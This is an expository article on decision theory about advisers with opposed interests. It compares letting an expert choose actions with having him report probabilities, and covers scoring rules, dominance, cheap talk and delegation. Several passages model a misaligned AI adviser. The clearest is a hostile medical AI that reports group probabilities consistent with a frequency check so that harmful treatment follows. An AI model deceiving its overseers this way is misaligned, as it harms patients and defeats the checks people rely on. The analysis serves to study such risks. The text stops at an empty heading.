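# How adversarial experts can steer decisions by choosing actions or by reporting probabilities

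## The decision problem and the two arrangements

People who make decisions often know less about the matter than the people they ask for advice. A patient relies on a doctor, a firm on the operators of its machines, and a town on a hydrologist. The adviser may not want exactly what the client wants. In economics, the principal is the person or body whose interests the decision should serve. The expert is the better-informed party. By convention, the principal is "she" and the expert is "he".

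The decision maker can draw on the expert's knowledge in two ways. Under direct selection, he chooses the action, perhaps within limits she has set beforehand, and she lets it go ahead. Under probability reporting, he only tells her how likely various things are, and she chooses the action. If they want the same thing, the difference is mostly one of convenience. It matters more when the expert has his own stake in the decision, and most when he wants her to do badly. Probability reporting may be safer in that case because he doesn't choose the action himself, but how much safer depends on what the probabilities refer to and how she uses them to choose an action.

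In the usual model of such a decision, a state is a fact that the principal does not know and her choice does not change, such as whether a river will flood. An action is something she can do. Action and state together produce an outcome, and her payoff u(a, s) is a number that measures how good the outcome of action a in state s is for her. If she gives each state s the probability p(s), the expected payoff of an action is the average of its payoffs weighted by probability, Σ p(s)·u(a, s). Her prior is the set of probabilities she holds before she hears from the expert.

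### A town and a river

The town and payoffs below are invented for illustration. The town puts the probability of a flood this season at 0.3 and has four possible actions.

| Action | Payoff if flood | Payoff if dry | Expected payoff at probability 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 7.0 |
| Build a barrier | 6 | 4 | 4.6 |
| Evacuate | 9 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Demolish the town | -20 | -20 | -20.0 |

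With only the prior, the town does nothing and has an expected payoff of 7. If an honest hydrologist knows for certain whether the flood will come, the town evacuates in flood years and does nothing in dry ones, which raises the expected payoff to 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 10 = 9.7. His knowledge is therefore worth 2.7 to the town.

A less certain hydrologist may still help. If the probability of a flood is p, the expected value is 10(1 − p) for doing nothing, 4 + 2p for the barrier and 9p for evacuation. Doing nothing is best up to p = 1/2, the barrier from there to p = 4/7, and evacuation above that. An honest expert who knew whether a flood was coming would therefore never choose the barrier. Demolition is worse than every alternative in both states. It is in the table because a list of possible actions usually includes some that only someone who wanted to cause harm would take.

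### Who turns the knowledge into an action

Direct selection requires a menu, the set of actions the expert may choose from. The town can let the hydrologist choose from all four actions or exclude some.

If the principal follows every recommendation, an expert who recommends actions has as much control as one who chooses them. In each state the town does whatever he names, so her right to refuse makes no difference. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, an uninformed principal rubber-stamps her subordinate's proposal for fear of picking something worse, which gives him real authority without formal authority. This is rational for her because they assume that the project he likes best also brings her a positive expected profit. That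 reason disappears if the expert wishes her harm, but he still controls the decision if she rubber-stamps his proposals out of habit.

The same logic applies to reports that do not look like recommendations. In Farrell and Rabin's *Cheap Talk* (1996), a firm must place a new employee, Sally, in a demanding or an undemanding job. Sally knows her ability and wants the job that fits it. She tells the firm only what her ability is, and by believing her, the firm "effectively delegates its action to Sally".

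The taxation principle in economics is a general version of this. A principal's decision rule is her fixed way of turning reports into actions. *Simple Delegated Choice* (Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart, 2022) states that every decision rule without randomness is equivalent to a menu. An expert who knows the rule can work out which actions he can trigger with a report, and he sends one that triggers the action he wants. If the town's rule is to do whatever is best at the probability the hydrologist reports, a report of 0.2 leads to doing nothing, 0.55 to a barrier and 0.9 to evacuation, while no report leads to demolition. Asking him for a probability under that rule gives him the same power over the town as letting him choose from the first three rows of the table.

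Probability reporting is thus not wholly different in kind from direct selection, but it can differ in practice. The principal may randomise, which takes her outside the principle as stated. She may also have private information, as in *Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026), so that the same report can lead her to different actions and the expert cannot be sure which she will take. Finally, she can later compare a reported probability with what happened and pay the expert accordingly.

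Commitment means that the principal fixes her decision rule in advance and follows it even if she regrets it after hearing a report. Cheap talk is communication that is "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable" (Farrell 1987, *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*). In the standard cheap-talk model, the principal cannot commit, so she hears the message, revises her beliefs and does what then looks best. Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course slides, that a principal who can commit can achieve more outcomes, because her action no longer has to be the best response to what she has just learned.

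The case for asking only for probabilities is older than these models and has little to do with hostile experts. Philosophers of science have long argued over whether a scientist who accepts a hypothesis makes a value judgment, since wrongly accepting it has bad consequences. One reply, as Henschen summarises it in *How Strong Is the Argument From Inductive Risk*, is that the scientist's real task is to assign probabilities to hypotheses, not to accept or reject them. The classic source for this reply is Jeffrey (1956), *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*. *The Case for Probabilistic Forecasting in Hydrology* makes a more practical argument, that probabilistic forecasts are more honest scientifically and let officials base flood warnings on risk. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, model this arrangement in medical treatment by AI. Their designer asks the system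 how patients' attributes relate to the need for treatment, then treats exactly those patients for whom the reported probability is at least one half.

### What the probabilities are about

A state forecast gives a probability for a fact that does not depend on the action taken. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who must decide whether to hold a ceremony in the park or rent a banquet hall. She chooses the park if the reported chance of rain is below some threshold. Her decision does not affect the weather, and everyone can see on the day whether it rained, whichever venue she chooses.

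A decision maker often needs a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of each outcome if she were to take a given action. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) considers a company choosing between solar and wind energy. An expert fills in a matrix with one row per action, giving, say, a 2/3 chance of profit from solar and 2/5 from wind. If the company then invests in solar, it learns whether solar is profitable but never learns whether wind would have been. An expert who influences the choice of action therefore also influences which of his forecasts can be checked against an outcome.

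The two kinds of forecast also differ in how much the principal must already know. If she knows what each action does in each state, she can use a state forecast to calculate the probability of an outcome under action a by adding up the probabilities of the states in which a leads to that outcome. The town can do this because it has the payoff table and lacks only p. A principal without such a table must also rely on the expert to tell her what her actions do. The expert can then make any action, even demolition, look best by reporting a false row.

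### Paying for an honest forecast

An expert with no stake in the decision has no reason to lie, but little reason to take care. A scoring rule pays him according to his forecast and what then happens. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a rule proper if, whatever he believes, reporting that belief maximises his expected payment, and strictly proper if every other report gives a lower expected payment. Chen and colleagues remark that a flat fee of $5 is proper, but it pays the same for every report and so gives him no reason to take care.

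The best-known strictly proper rule comes from the weather service. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that forecasters were "playing the system", shading their forecasts to suit the way their superiors graded them. He proposed adding up the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and what occurred, counting 1 for the class of weather that came and 0 for the others. A low score is good. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that both sign conventions are in use and that most recent authors treat the score as a penalty. For paying an expert the other sign is handier. In the form that Chen and colleagues use, the quadratic rule pays

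S(r, x) = 2r(x) − Σ r(y)²,

where r is the reported distribution, x is the outcome that occurs and the sum runs over all possible outcomes y. This is simply one minus Brier's score.

Suppose the hydrologist believes that the probability of a flood is 0.3. If he reports 0.3, the sum of squares is 0.09 + 0.49 = 0.58. He receives 0.6 − 0.58 = 0.02 in a flood and 1.4 − 0.58 = 0.82 in a dry season, so he expects 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.7 × 0.82 = 0.58. He expects 0.56 if he reports 0.2 instead, and 0.40 if he reports zero. With two outcomes, reporting r while believing q reduces the amount he expects to receive by 2(r − q)², which is zero only when r = q. Brier's own illustration uses the same probabilities, but with a score for which lower is better. Over ten days with rain on three, forecasting 0.3 every day scores 0.42 and forecasting 0.2 scores 0.44.

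The formula also shows how much expected pay an expert loses by lying. To move the town from doing nothing to building a barrier, a hydrologist who believes 0.3 has to report slightly more than 0.5, which loses him about 0.08. He could easily gain more than that from the barrier if, for example, his brother-in-law works in construction. Multiplying all the payments by a positive constant keeps the rule proper, so the town can increase the loss from lying, but it needs some idea of how much he stands to gain. With conditional forecasts, an expert can also raise his pay through a report that changes which action the principal tries.

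### What the expert wants

An expert may be at odds with the principal in different ways. A biased expert would prefer a different action from hers in some situations without being against her. Khodabakhsh and colleagues write his utility from an action as its value to the principal plus a fixed bias that she knows. In their example, an equipment operator and his firm both want the right machine for the job, but only the firm pays for it. Boutilier's weather forecaster is related to the owner of the banquet hall. The principal may also be unsure of the bias. In an example from *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025), Bob's utility is Alice's plus a constant, either +4 or −3, and she does not know which.

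A score-seeking expert cares only about his payment. Chen and colleagues explicitly assume that experts are score-seeking, and most work on scoring rules does the same without much discussion. Boutilier calls this assumption "patently false" for many real uses of forecasts. But it does make honest state forecasts easy to obtain. Under a strictly proper rule, a score-seeking hydrologist reports what he believes, since his report cannot affect whether the river rises.

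An adversarial expert tries to minimize the principal's expected payoff, so his utility is −u(a, s). Demolition is the best row in the table for him, whereas the brother-in-law's friend at the hydrology office would hate it because it leaves nobody to buy barriers.

Few real advisers are adversarial, but a user cannot rule out any particular output from an AI system that has gone wrong. Dworczak and Smolin, who mainly have AI systems in mind, therefore assume the worst. They also mention a literal adversary, an enemy who intercepts and rewrites messages between two allies. In their model, the adviser is honest with a known probability α, the alignment probability, and otherwise may send any message. The principal weights her payoff with the honest adviser by α and her worst possible payoff by 1 − α.

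Much of the theory concerns the milder motives. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008), for instance, studies an expert who is informed but biased. Dworczak and Smolin reviewed the models in which a sender is truthful with some probability and otherwise free to manipulate. They report that in nearly all of them the manipulator has known preferences, often the same in every state, such as wanting the receiver to believe that some quantity is high. Fudenberg and Liang are an exception, since their misaligned AI's preferences are exactly opposite to the designer's.

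Results about biased experts need not hold when the expert is adversarial, and cheap talk is the clearest example. Wolitzky explains that when the parties' interests coincide, there is an equilibrium in which the expert reveals everything. With a moderate bias of the kind economists usually study, he can still reveal something, and more as the bias shrinks. He shares information because he also does worse when the decision maker is uninformed. When his payoff is exactly the negative of hers, every equilibrium gives both of them the same expected payoffs as one in which his messages are noise. She can guarantee herself the value of acting on her prior by ignoring him, and he can keep her from getting more by babbling. Wolitzky cautions that the result requires payoffs that are opposite in size as well as in order, so it doesn't extend to an expert who merely ranks the actions in reverse.

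## What an adversarial expert can bring about under each arrangement

A principal who knows that her expert is against her can act on her prior instead. Many principals don't know this, or follow a fixed rule for using the expert. Suppose she follows such a rule, and either carries out whatever action he chooses or takes the action that would be best if his probabilities were true. The harm he can do then depends on which actions he can bring about.

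Under direct selection he can cause every action on the menu. Under state forecasts he supplies only the probabilities, so he can cause an action only if some set of probabilities makes it the principal's best choice. The reachable actions are therefore those a for which some report r satisfies

Σ r(s)·u(a, s) ≥ Σ r(s)·u(b, s) for every action b.

Boutilier describes the same set in terms of beliefs. Each action has a region of probabilities where it is optimal, and that region may be empty, as it is for demolition.

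### Why some actions are out of reach

Demolition is easy to rule out because every other action does better in both states. An action can also be ruled out when no single alternative beats it in both. Suppose the town could lay sandbags, for a payoff of 4 in a flood and 4.5 in a dry season. Doing nothing is worse in a flood, and the barrier and evacuation are both worse in a dry season. But tossing a coin between doing nothing and evacuating averages 4.5 in a flood and 5 in a dry season, which beats sandbags in both states. So whatever the probability of a flood, at least one of those two actions is better than sandbags, and the town never lays them.

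A random choice like this is called a mixture, and a single action chosen for certain counts as one too. A mixture strictly dominates an action if its expected payoff is higher in every state. In any problem with finitely many actions and states, an action is optimal for some belief exactly when no mixture strictly dominates it. The usual modern citation for this standard lemma is Pearce (1984), *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*. Battigalli (2026), in *Justifiability and Dominance*, calls it the Wald-Pearce lemma because Abraham Wald had found a related result in statistics in the 1940s.

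One half of the proof reuses the coin-toss argument. If a mixture of actions has a higher expected payoff than action a in every state, it also does at every belief. The mixture's expected payoff is an average over the actions in it, so at each belief at least one of those actions beats a, and a is never optimal.

The other half relies on von Neumann's minimax theorem. Battigalli sets up a contest in which one player picks a belief and the other picks a mixture to replace a, receiving the resulting gain in expected payoff. If a is not optimal at any belief, the second player can gain something whatever belief the first player picks. By the minimax theorem, the second player does just as well if he has to move first. So there must be one mixture that gains at every belief, including those that assign probability 1 to a single state, and that mixture strictly dominates a.

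So by the theorem, if there is a better choice for each belief, then there is a single choice that is better for every belief. This would be false without mixtures, as the sandbag example shows.

This can also be shown on a graph, in a way close to the proof that Dworczak and Smolin give for advice problems. Each action is a point, with its flood payoff on the horizontal axis and its dry payoff on the vertical. Mixtures of actions fill the polygon between the points. A belief fixes the slope of a line, and the best action at that belief is the last point the line touches as it moves up and to the right. The barrier, evacuation and doing nothing are on the polygon's upper-right edge. Sandbags are inside the polygon and demolition is at its bottom left corner, so neither is the best action at any belief.

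### The town with a hostile hydrologist

Suppose the hydrologist is adversarial and knows for certain whether the flood will come. If the town believes his probabilities, he can make it do nothing before a flood by reporting 0, or evacuate needlessly before a dry season by reporting 1.

| Arrangement | Flood (probability 0.3) | Dry season (probability 0.7) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore him | Do nothing, 0 | Do nothing, 10 | 7 |
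| Believe his probabilities | Do nothing, 0 | Evacuate, 0 | 0 |
| Let him choose from all four actions | Demolish, -20 | Demolish, -20 | -20 |
| Let him choose, without demolition | Do nothing, 0 | Evacuate, 0 | 0 |

Probability reporting leaves the town 20 better off than an unrestricted choice does, and all of that difference comes from demolition. If the town removes demolition from the menu, the two arrangements give the same result, because the hydrologist has the same three actions to choose from. The town can use its payoff table to see that demolition should be removed, and it needs that table anyway to turn a state forecast into an action. A principal who can benefit from the lemma can usually also remove such actions from the menu.

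The hydrologist can harm the town even if he knows no more than it does. He can report a probability of 1, which makes the town evacuate, and evacuating is worth only 2.7 at the prior. If he knows the state, he can pick the wrong action for each season and reduce the town's value from 2.7 to 0.

Excluding dominated actions also protects the town less than it might seem. Sandbags are dominated but never the worst action, so preventing the hydrologist from bringing them about protects nobody. An action he can still bring about may be terrible. Suppose the town could evacuate and sell the empty houses for scrap. In a flood the payoff is 9.1, because the houses are lost anyway and the scrap brings in a little money. In a dry season the payoff is -50. This is the best action if the probability of a flood is above roughly 0.998, so a hydrologist who reports 1 before a dry season can bring it about.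 Believing him now gives an expected payoff of 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × (-50) = -35, and letting him choose from all five actions gives -41. The gap between the arrangements has shrunk to 6, and both are worse than demolishing the town. State forecasts give good protection only if no action is right in an extreme case and ruinous otherwise, and emergency plans tend to include a few such actions.

(If the scrap were worthless, the two kinds of evacuation would tie at a reported probability of exactly 1, and the result would depend on how the town breaks ties. That is a rare coincidence. *Robust Predictions in Games with Rational Inattention* (2023) contains a proof that, for almost all payoffs, every action that no mixture strictly dominates is the only best action at some belief.)

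Checking reports against known frequencies helps in some cases but not others. Fudenberg and Liang imagine a treatment that 40% of patients need. Treating a patient is worth 1 if the patient needs it and -1 if not. The patients fall into two identifiable groups, one with 40% of them, who all need treatment, and one with 60%, who don't. A hostile AI reports that the probability of needing treatment is zero in the smaller group and two thirds in the larger. These reports agree with the known 40% overall, so the check doesn't detect the lie. The designer treats the entire larger group and gets -0.6, which is as bad as the worst result the AI could cause by picking the patients itself. Treating nobody would have given 0.

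The check is more useful when one group is much larger than the other. If only 25% of patients need treatment and the attribute separates 1% of patients from the other 99%, the AI can't get the large group treated, because it would have to report that at least half of that group needs treatment. The most it can do is cause the wrong treatment decision for the 1%.

The lemma also covers only a single decision. An expert who reports more than once while a plan unfolds can bring about a dominated sequence of actions. In an example from *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (de Oliveira and Lamba, 2025), a project needs two rounds of investment at a cost of 1 each, and returns 4 if conditions turn out well and nothing if they don't. Investing once and then pulling back loses 1 in either case, so never starting would have been better. But a sensible chief executive does this when good news is followed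 by bad news, and an adversarial expert can invent both. He would give himself away if he did this to every firm, because de Oliveira and Lamba calculate that honest information would lead at most two thirds of firms to invest and then pull back.

### Forecasts of what each action would do

All of this assumes that the principal knows what her actions do in each state. If she doesn't, and takes whichever action has the best conditional forecast, the lemma no longer applies, because false forecasts can make even a dominated action look best. For example, a hydrologist could falsely tell a town that has no payoff table that demolition will make room for a reservoir and make everyone rich.

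The decision maker's own knowledge still limits the expert. If she is sure that one action is worth 7, he can't talk her into another that she is sure can't bring more than 6. But he can draw her away from the familiar action by promising more than 7 from an unfamiliar one, or push her back to it by saying that all the unfamiliar ones are worse.

A town that has the payoff table but asks for conditional forecasts can recover the protection by checking that the forecasts all imply the same flood probability, though it would be simpler to ask the hydrologist only for that probability. If he forecasts an expected payoff of 3 from doing nothing, he implies a flood probability of 0.7, which makes the expected payoff from evacuation 6.3. A forecast of 2 for evacuation would therefore contradict his first forecast.

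Without such a table, the expert often doesn't need to lie about the action the principal takes. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) calls a conditional forecast observationally correct if it is right for every action the principal might take after hearing it, even if it is wrong about all the others. In one of the paper's examples, the better of two actions succeeds half the time and the worse a quarter of the time. The expert forecasts 0.2 for the better action and, truthfully, 0.25 for the worse. The principal takes the worse action, and even if she does so a hundred times, the results will be consistent with the expert's forecast. The expert in the example does this to earn a higher score, but the outcome would also suit an adversary.

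A decision maker can't always fall back on a forecast that isn't conditional on her own choice. Boeken and colleagues describe officials who impose social distancing whenever a forecast puts the probability of many infections above one half. In their simplified example, infections are always low with distancing and always high without it. Any single forecast of infections then turns out wrong, because the officials' response to it changes the result. To forecast correctly, the expert has to say what would happen both with and without distancing. Officials who don't already know what distancing does have to trust him on both.

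### Ignoring the expert

A principal who knows that the expert is adversarial can ignore him and keep the value of acting on her prior, as in cheap talk with exactly opposed payoffs. This floor, V₀, is 7 for the town.

He can also keep her from getting more than V₀ by sending the same message whatever he knows. Her action can then be random, but it can't depend on the state. Her expected payoff is therefore an average of what her actions are worth at the prior, and none of them is worth more than V₀. So V₀ is exactly what she gets if both of them play well. This holds even if she can commit to a decision rule in advance, so a clever rule doesn't help her against an expert who is certainly hostile. It also holds for conditional forecasts, as long as she has some prior view of what each action would do. If the forecasts are false, the lemma may no longer protect her, but she can still ignore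 them.

Direct selection has no equivalent of ignoring him once he has the choice. With a menu M, an adversary who knows the state leaves her with

Σ p(s) · (the lowest payoff in state s from any action in M).

In each state this lowest payoff is no higher than the payoff of any action on the menu. Her total is therefore no higher than the prior value of the worst action she has allowed, and usually lower. If the town lets the hydrologist choose between doing nothing and building the barrier, he does nothing before a flood and builds before a dry season, which gives the town 0.7 × 4 = 2.8. Doing nothing is worth 7 at the prior and the barrier 4.6, so the town does worse by letting him choose than it would with either action alone. It gets back to 7 only if doing nothing is the sole action on the menu, or if it takes the decision away from him.

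If the town ignores an honest expert, it loses the 2.7 that his knowledge was worth. A principal who isn't sure whether her expert is honest or adversarial will want to believe him only partly, to a degree that depends on how likely he is to be honest.

### What still separates the two arrangements

If the principal can list her actions and knows their payoffs, removing the bad ones from the expert's menu makes her almost as safe as asking him only for state forecasts. The difference in safety is larger when the list is long or open-ended. If a town council lets a hydrologist take any action he likes, he may do something it never thought to forbid. If he only reports the chance of a flood, the council chooses among actions it has thought of itself and can examine its choice closely before acting. However, it may overlook a good action that an honest hydrologist would have found.

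The two arrangements also differ in how they use the decision maker's own information. Suppose the town has a river gauge that the hydrologist can't see, which reads high before 80% of floods and before 20% of dry seasons. If the town acts on the gauge alone, it evacuates after a high reading and does nothing after a low one, for an expected payoff of 0.24 × 9 + 0.56 × 10 = 7.76. If the hydrologist chooses the action, the gauge has no effect unless the town tells him the reading or adjusts his menu to fit it. If he reports a probability instead, the town can combine his report with the reading. As long as his evidence is independent of the gauge given the state, Bayes' rule turns his report of 0.5 into 0.8 after a high reading and 0.2 after a low one. The town then evacuates in the first case and does nothing in the second, and he can't tell in advance which action his report will lead to.

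The gauge stops protecting the town if he reports 0 or 1 and the town believes him, because no reading can change a belief held with certainty. The town has to be willing to treat such reports as less than certain. It can decide to do so after hearing the report, for example if he says a flood is certain during a drought. If he chooses the action himself, the town may already be empty by then. Dworczak and Smolin are cautiously optimistic about AI advice on the condition that the human "retains final authority over actions". They note that when the principal in their model has no information of her own, she is in effect choosing which decisions to delegate. Much of the advantage of reports over choices therefore depends on her having information to check the reports against and using it.

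Reports also leave a better record. An evacuation in a dry season may have been a reasonable decision that turned out badly, but a forecast that a flood was certain is wrong if the season is dry. Under the quadratic rule, that forecast pays -1, where an honest report of zero would have paid 1. The lower payment won't deter an expert who cares only about doing harm, but it may deter one who also wants money, and the town can use the record to dismiss either of them. With conditional forecasts, the record is incomplete because forecasts for actions not taken can't be checked. Boeken and colleagues show that if the principal always takes the action with the best forecast, no scoring rule can make honesty about the other actions strictly better for the expert than lying about them.

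## When it pays to let a biased expert choose

The hydrologist with a brother-in-law in construction wants the town to be safe but also wants it to build a little more than it needs. A principal with such an expert can do better by letting him decide than by asking him what he knows, even though his decision will predictably be slightly wrong. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model behind this result.

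### Why a biased expert stays vague

Suppose the town has to choose the height of a levee. The right height, θ, is between 0 and 1 metre, and the town considers every height in that range equally likely. If it builds to height a, it loses (a − θ)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The hydrologist knows θ, but his own loss is (a − θ − b)², so he always wants the levee b metres higher than the right height. The town knows b but can't commit to a decision rule, so it listens to him and then builds to the average of the heights it still thinks possible.

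The expert can't credibly tell the town the exact value of θ. If the town believed him, he would report θ + b and get the levee he wanted. If the town subtracted b to correct for this, he would report θ + 2b.

A vague report can still be credible. Let b be 0.1, and suppose the expert says "low" if θ is below 0.3 and "high" otherwise. The town builds to 0.15 after "low" and to 0.65 after "high", the midpoints of the two ranges. If θ is exactly 0.3, he wants a levee of 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so he is indifferent. If θ is lower, he prefers 0.15, and if it is higher, he prefers 0.65. He has no reason to lie, because saying "high" when θ is below 0.3 would raise the levee by half a metre, and he wants it only ten centimetres higher.

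Sobel and Crawford showed that in every equilibrium of their model, the expert reveals only which interval the state is in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, later repaired the proof that such equilibria exist.) At each boundary between intervals, his preferred action has to be halfway between the two actions he can bring about, which makes each interval 4b longer than the one below it. Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, show that with N intervals, the i-th has length 1/N + 2b(2i − N − 1). The shortest must have a positive length, so N intervals are possible only if b < 1/(2N(N − 1)). The limit is 1/24 for four intervals, 1/12 for three and 1/4 for two, so an expert with a bias of 1/4 or more can't credibly tell the town anything about the state.

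The town's average squared error within an interval of length ℓ is ℓ²/12, and θ falls in that interval with probability ℓ. Adding up ℓ³/12 over all the intervals gives an expected loss of

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

If the N intervals were equal, the loss would be 1/(12N²), and the other term is the extra loss from their being unequal. Equilibria with fewer intervals always exist, including one where the town ignores him. But he and the town both prefer more intervals, so economists usually assume the largest possible N, which is also the assumption most favourable to talk.

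### What talk and delegation cost

If the hydrologist chooses the height, he always builds to θ + b, and the town loses b². If the town ignores him and builds to half a metre, it loses 1/12, or about 0.083.

| Bias b | Intervals | Loss with talk | Loss with delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
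| 0.27 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.073 |
| 0.35 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.123 |

Delegation is better in every row but the last. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found more generally that a principal prefers to delegate unless the conflict of interest is too large relative to her uncertainty. For the uniform state and squared loss used here, Ottaviani (2000), in *The Economics of Advice*, showed that delegation is better whenever talk conveys any information. Talk's loss exceeds delegation's by 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 4)/3, which is positive for any N of 2 or more.

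At a bias of 0.1, delegation makes the levee ten centimetres too high every time. With talk, the levee is the right height on average, but it can be up to 35 centimetres off when the hydrologist says "high", and squared loss gives large errors extra weight. For small biases, the expected loss is roughly b/3 with talk and b² with delegation, so halving the bias halves the loss from talk but cuts the loss from delegation to a quarter.

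The hydrologist also does worse by advising than by choosing the height himself. The town's corrections remove his bias on average, so his expected loss when he advises is the town's loss plus b², or 0.041 in the example. If he chooses the height, he loses nothing. When his bias is between 0.25 and about 0.289, the town should let him choose even though it could learn nothing from his advice. The town would do better to ignore him only when his bias is above 1/(2√3), or about 0.289, because b² then exceeds 1/12.

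Delegation works here because the town gives up the power to overrule him. If it could lower the levee after seeing his choice, that choice would become another message he could exaggerate. Dessein found that even keeping a veto usually hurts the principal unless the conflict is extreme.

A client who always follows reported values to the letter gets the same result as one who delegates. But Ottaviani shows that she is worse off if the adviser also has more sceptical clients and can't tell them apart. If a share p of clients are sceptical, there is an equilibrium in which he reports θ + b/(1 − p). The sceptics subtract the exaggeration and learn θ exactly, while the others act on the inflated figure. With a bias of 0.1 and half the clients sceptical, he exaggerates by 0.2. The trusting clients lose 0.04 each and the sceptics nothing, an average of 0.02, which is twice what everyone would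 lose if they were all trusting. (This requires that he can recommend values above 1.)

### Replacing the biased expert with an adversary

The hydrologist's preferred levee gets higher by a centimetre whenever the right one does, so the error from delegation never exceeds b. An adversary wants the height farthest from the right one. If the levee must be between 0 and 1 metre, he builds a full metre when θ is below one half and nothing when it is above. The expected loss is

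2 ∫ θ² dθ, taken from 1/2 to 1, which is 7/12.

This loss is about 0.583, seven times the 1/12 the town would lose with no information. Without a limit on the height, he could do unlimited damage. If he can only talk, the town loses no more than 1/12, because it can ignore him.

An adversary is a problem more because of the direction of his wishes than because of how far they are from the town's. An expert so biased that he builds a full metre whatever the river is like gives the town a loss of 1/3. That is much worse than ignoring him, but he at least gets the height right when a high levee is needed, while an adversary never does.

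Delegating to an expert can be a mistake even if he is unlikely to be an adversary. Suppose the hydrologist probably has a bias of 0.1 but may be an adversary. Letting him choose is better than ignoring him only if the probability that he is an adversary is below about 13%. Even if he would otherwise be unbiased, the limit is only 1/7, or about 14%.

Delegation can also lose its advantage when no one is hostile. Suppose the town thinks the hydrologist is equally likely to want the levee 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low. Ottaviani shows that talk then works better than delegation. If he reports his preferred height and it is 0.6, the right height is 0.5 or 0.7 with equal probability, so the town's best response is to build to 0.6. Because the town builds what he reports, he has no reason to exaggerate. This reasoning fails near the ends of the range, and the town never builds below 0.1 or above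 0.9. The town's expected loss from talk is b² − 4b³/3, or about 0.0087, compared with 0.0100 from letting him build whatever he likes.

The ranking also depends on how much the expert knows. According to *Informational control and organizational design*, communication beats delegation to a perfectly informed expert if the principal can limit how precise the expert's information is. Suppose the hydrologist can measure only which fifth of the range θ is in, and the town builds to the middle of the fifth he reports. Reporting the next fifth up would raise the levee by 0.2. He wants it only 0.1 higher, so he gains nothing by lying. The town's loss is 0.0033, a third of what it loses by delegating to an expert who knows θ exactly.

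Public news can also matter, because the number of messages an expert can credibly send changes abruptly at certain levels of bias. Jain and Roy consider a manager who wants a larger factory than headquarters does, especially when demand is strong. In their main example, publishing a precise demand forecast lets him credibly distinguish five levels of local conditions when demand is weak, but none when it is strong. The best forecast for headquarters is deliberately less precise. It lets him distinguish four levels after one of its two possible reports and two levels after the other.

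### When the choice is only yes or no

Many decisions are yes or no, unlike the choice of a levee's height. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, study a principal who must accept or reject a project on the advice of an expert biased towards acceptance. In their model, delegating the decision to the expert gives exactly the same outcome as asking for advice whenever that advice is informative. When it isn't, the principal does strictly better by keeping the decision.

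For example, suppose a bank earns 1 on a good loan and loses 2 on a bad one. A loan officer knows the probability that each applicant's loan will be good, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The bank wants to lend to anyone whose probability is above 2/3. The officer shares the bank's gains and losses but also gets a bonus of 1 for each good loan, so he recommends everyone above 1/2.

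The bank knows that it would reject some of the applicants he recommends if it had his information. But their average probability of repaying is 3/4, so the bank is better off approving them all. It earns 0.125 per applicant, the same as if he made the decisions. If the bank had his information and decided without his bias, it would earn 0.167. Without his information, it would lend to nobody and earn 0.

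With a bonus of 5, the officer would recommend every applicant whose probability of repayment is above 1/4. Their average probability is only 0.625, so the bank would ignore him and earn 0. If the bank let him decide, it would lose 0.094 per applicant. An adversarial officer who could approve loans would approve exactly those the bank should reject, costing the bank 0.667 per applicant.

Asking for advice works as well as delegating here because the bank can only follow the officer's recommendation or ignore it, so it can't partly correct for his bias. If the bank follows the recommendation, the officer gets the decision he wants and has no reason to distort his advice further. The town, by contrast, can respond to exaggeration by building a slightly lower levee, which leads the hydrologist to exaggerate more until only vague messages are credible. For a yes-or-no decision, then, the principal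 loses nothing by keeping the final say, and she can overrule the expert if he turns out to be worse than she thought.

If the bank has evidence of its own, keeping the final say can be more useful. Garfagnini and colleagues compare talk with letting the principal decide the clear cases herself and delegate the rest. Both give the same results if the expert can say only yes or no, but talk can be better if he can send at least three messages. When the officer says "perhaps", the bank can lend if its own evidence is strong and refuse if it is weak. Requiring both to approve each loan is worse than talk, because the officer can rely on the bank to catch bad loans and so approves too many.

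In *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024), a principal has an algorithm's prediction and must decide whether to act on it or pass the case to a person. For example, a child protection agency might pass a case to a social worker who knows more about it than the algorithm but may investigate too little because investigations are a burden to him. He privately sees one of two possible pieces of evidence. Xu proves that passing him the case is strictly better than acting on the prediction exactly when he would investigate after seeing one piece but not the other, and the agency would agree with both choices if it saw his evidence.

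Suppose that the agency wants to investigate when the risk is above 0.5, but the expert investigates only when it is above 0.7. He is useful if his evidence changes the risk to 0.3 or 0.8, but not if the two possible risks are 0.3 and 0.6, because then he never investigates. The condition is this strict only because he has two possible pieces of evidence. The loan officer approves everyone between 1/2 and 2/3 against the bank's interests, yet the bank still gains from his judgment.

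### Authority and communication in the laboratory

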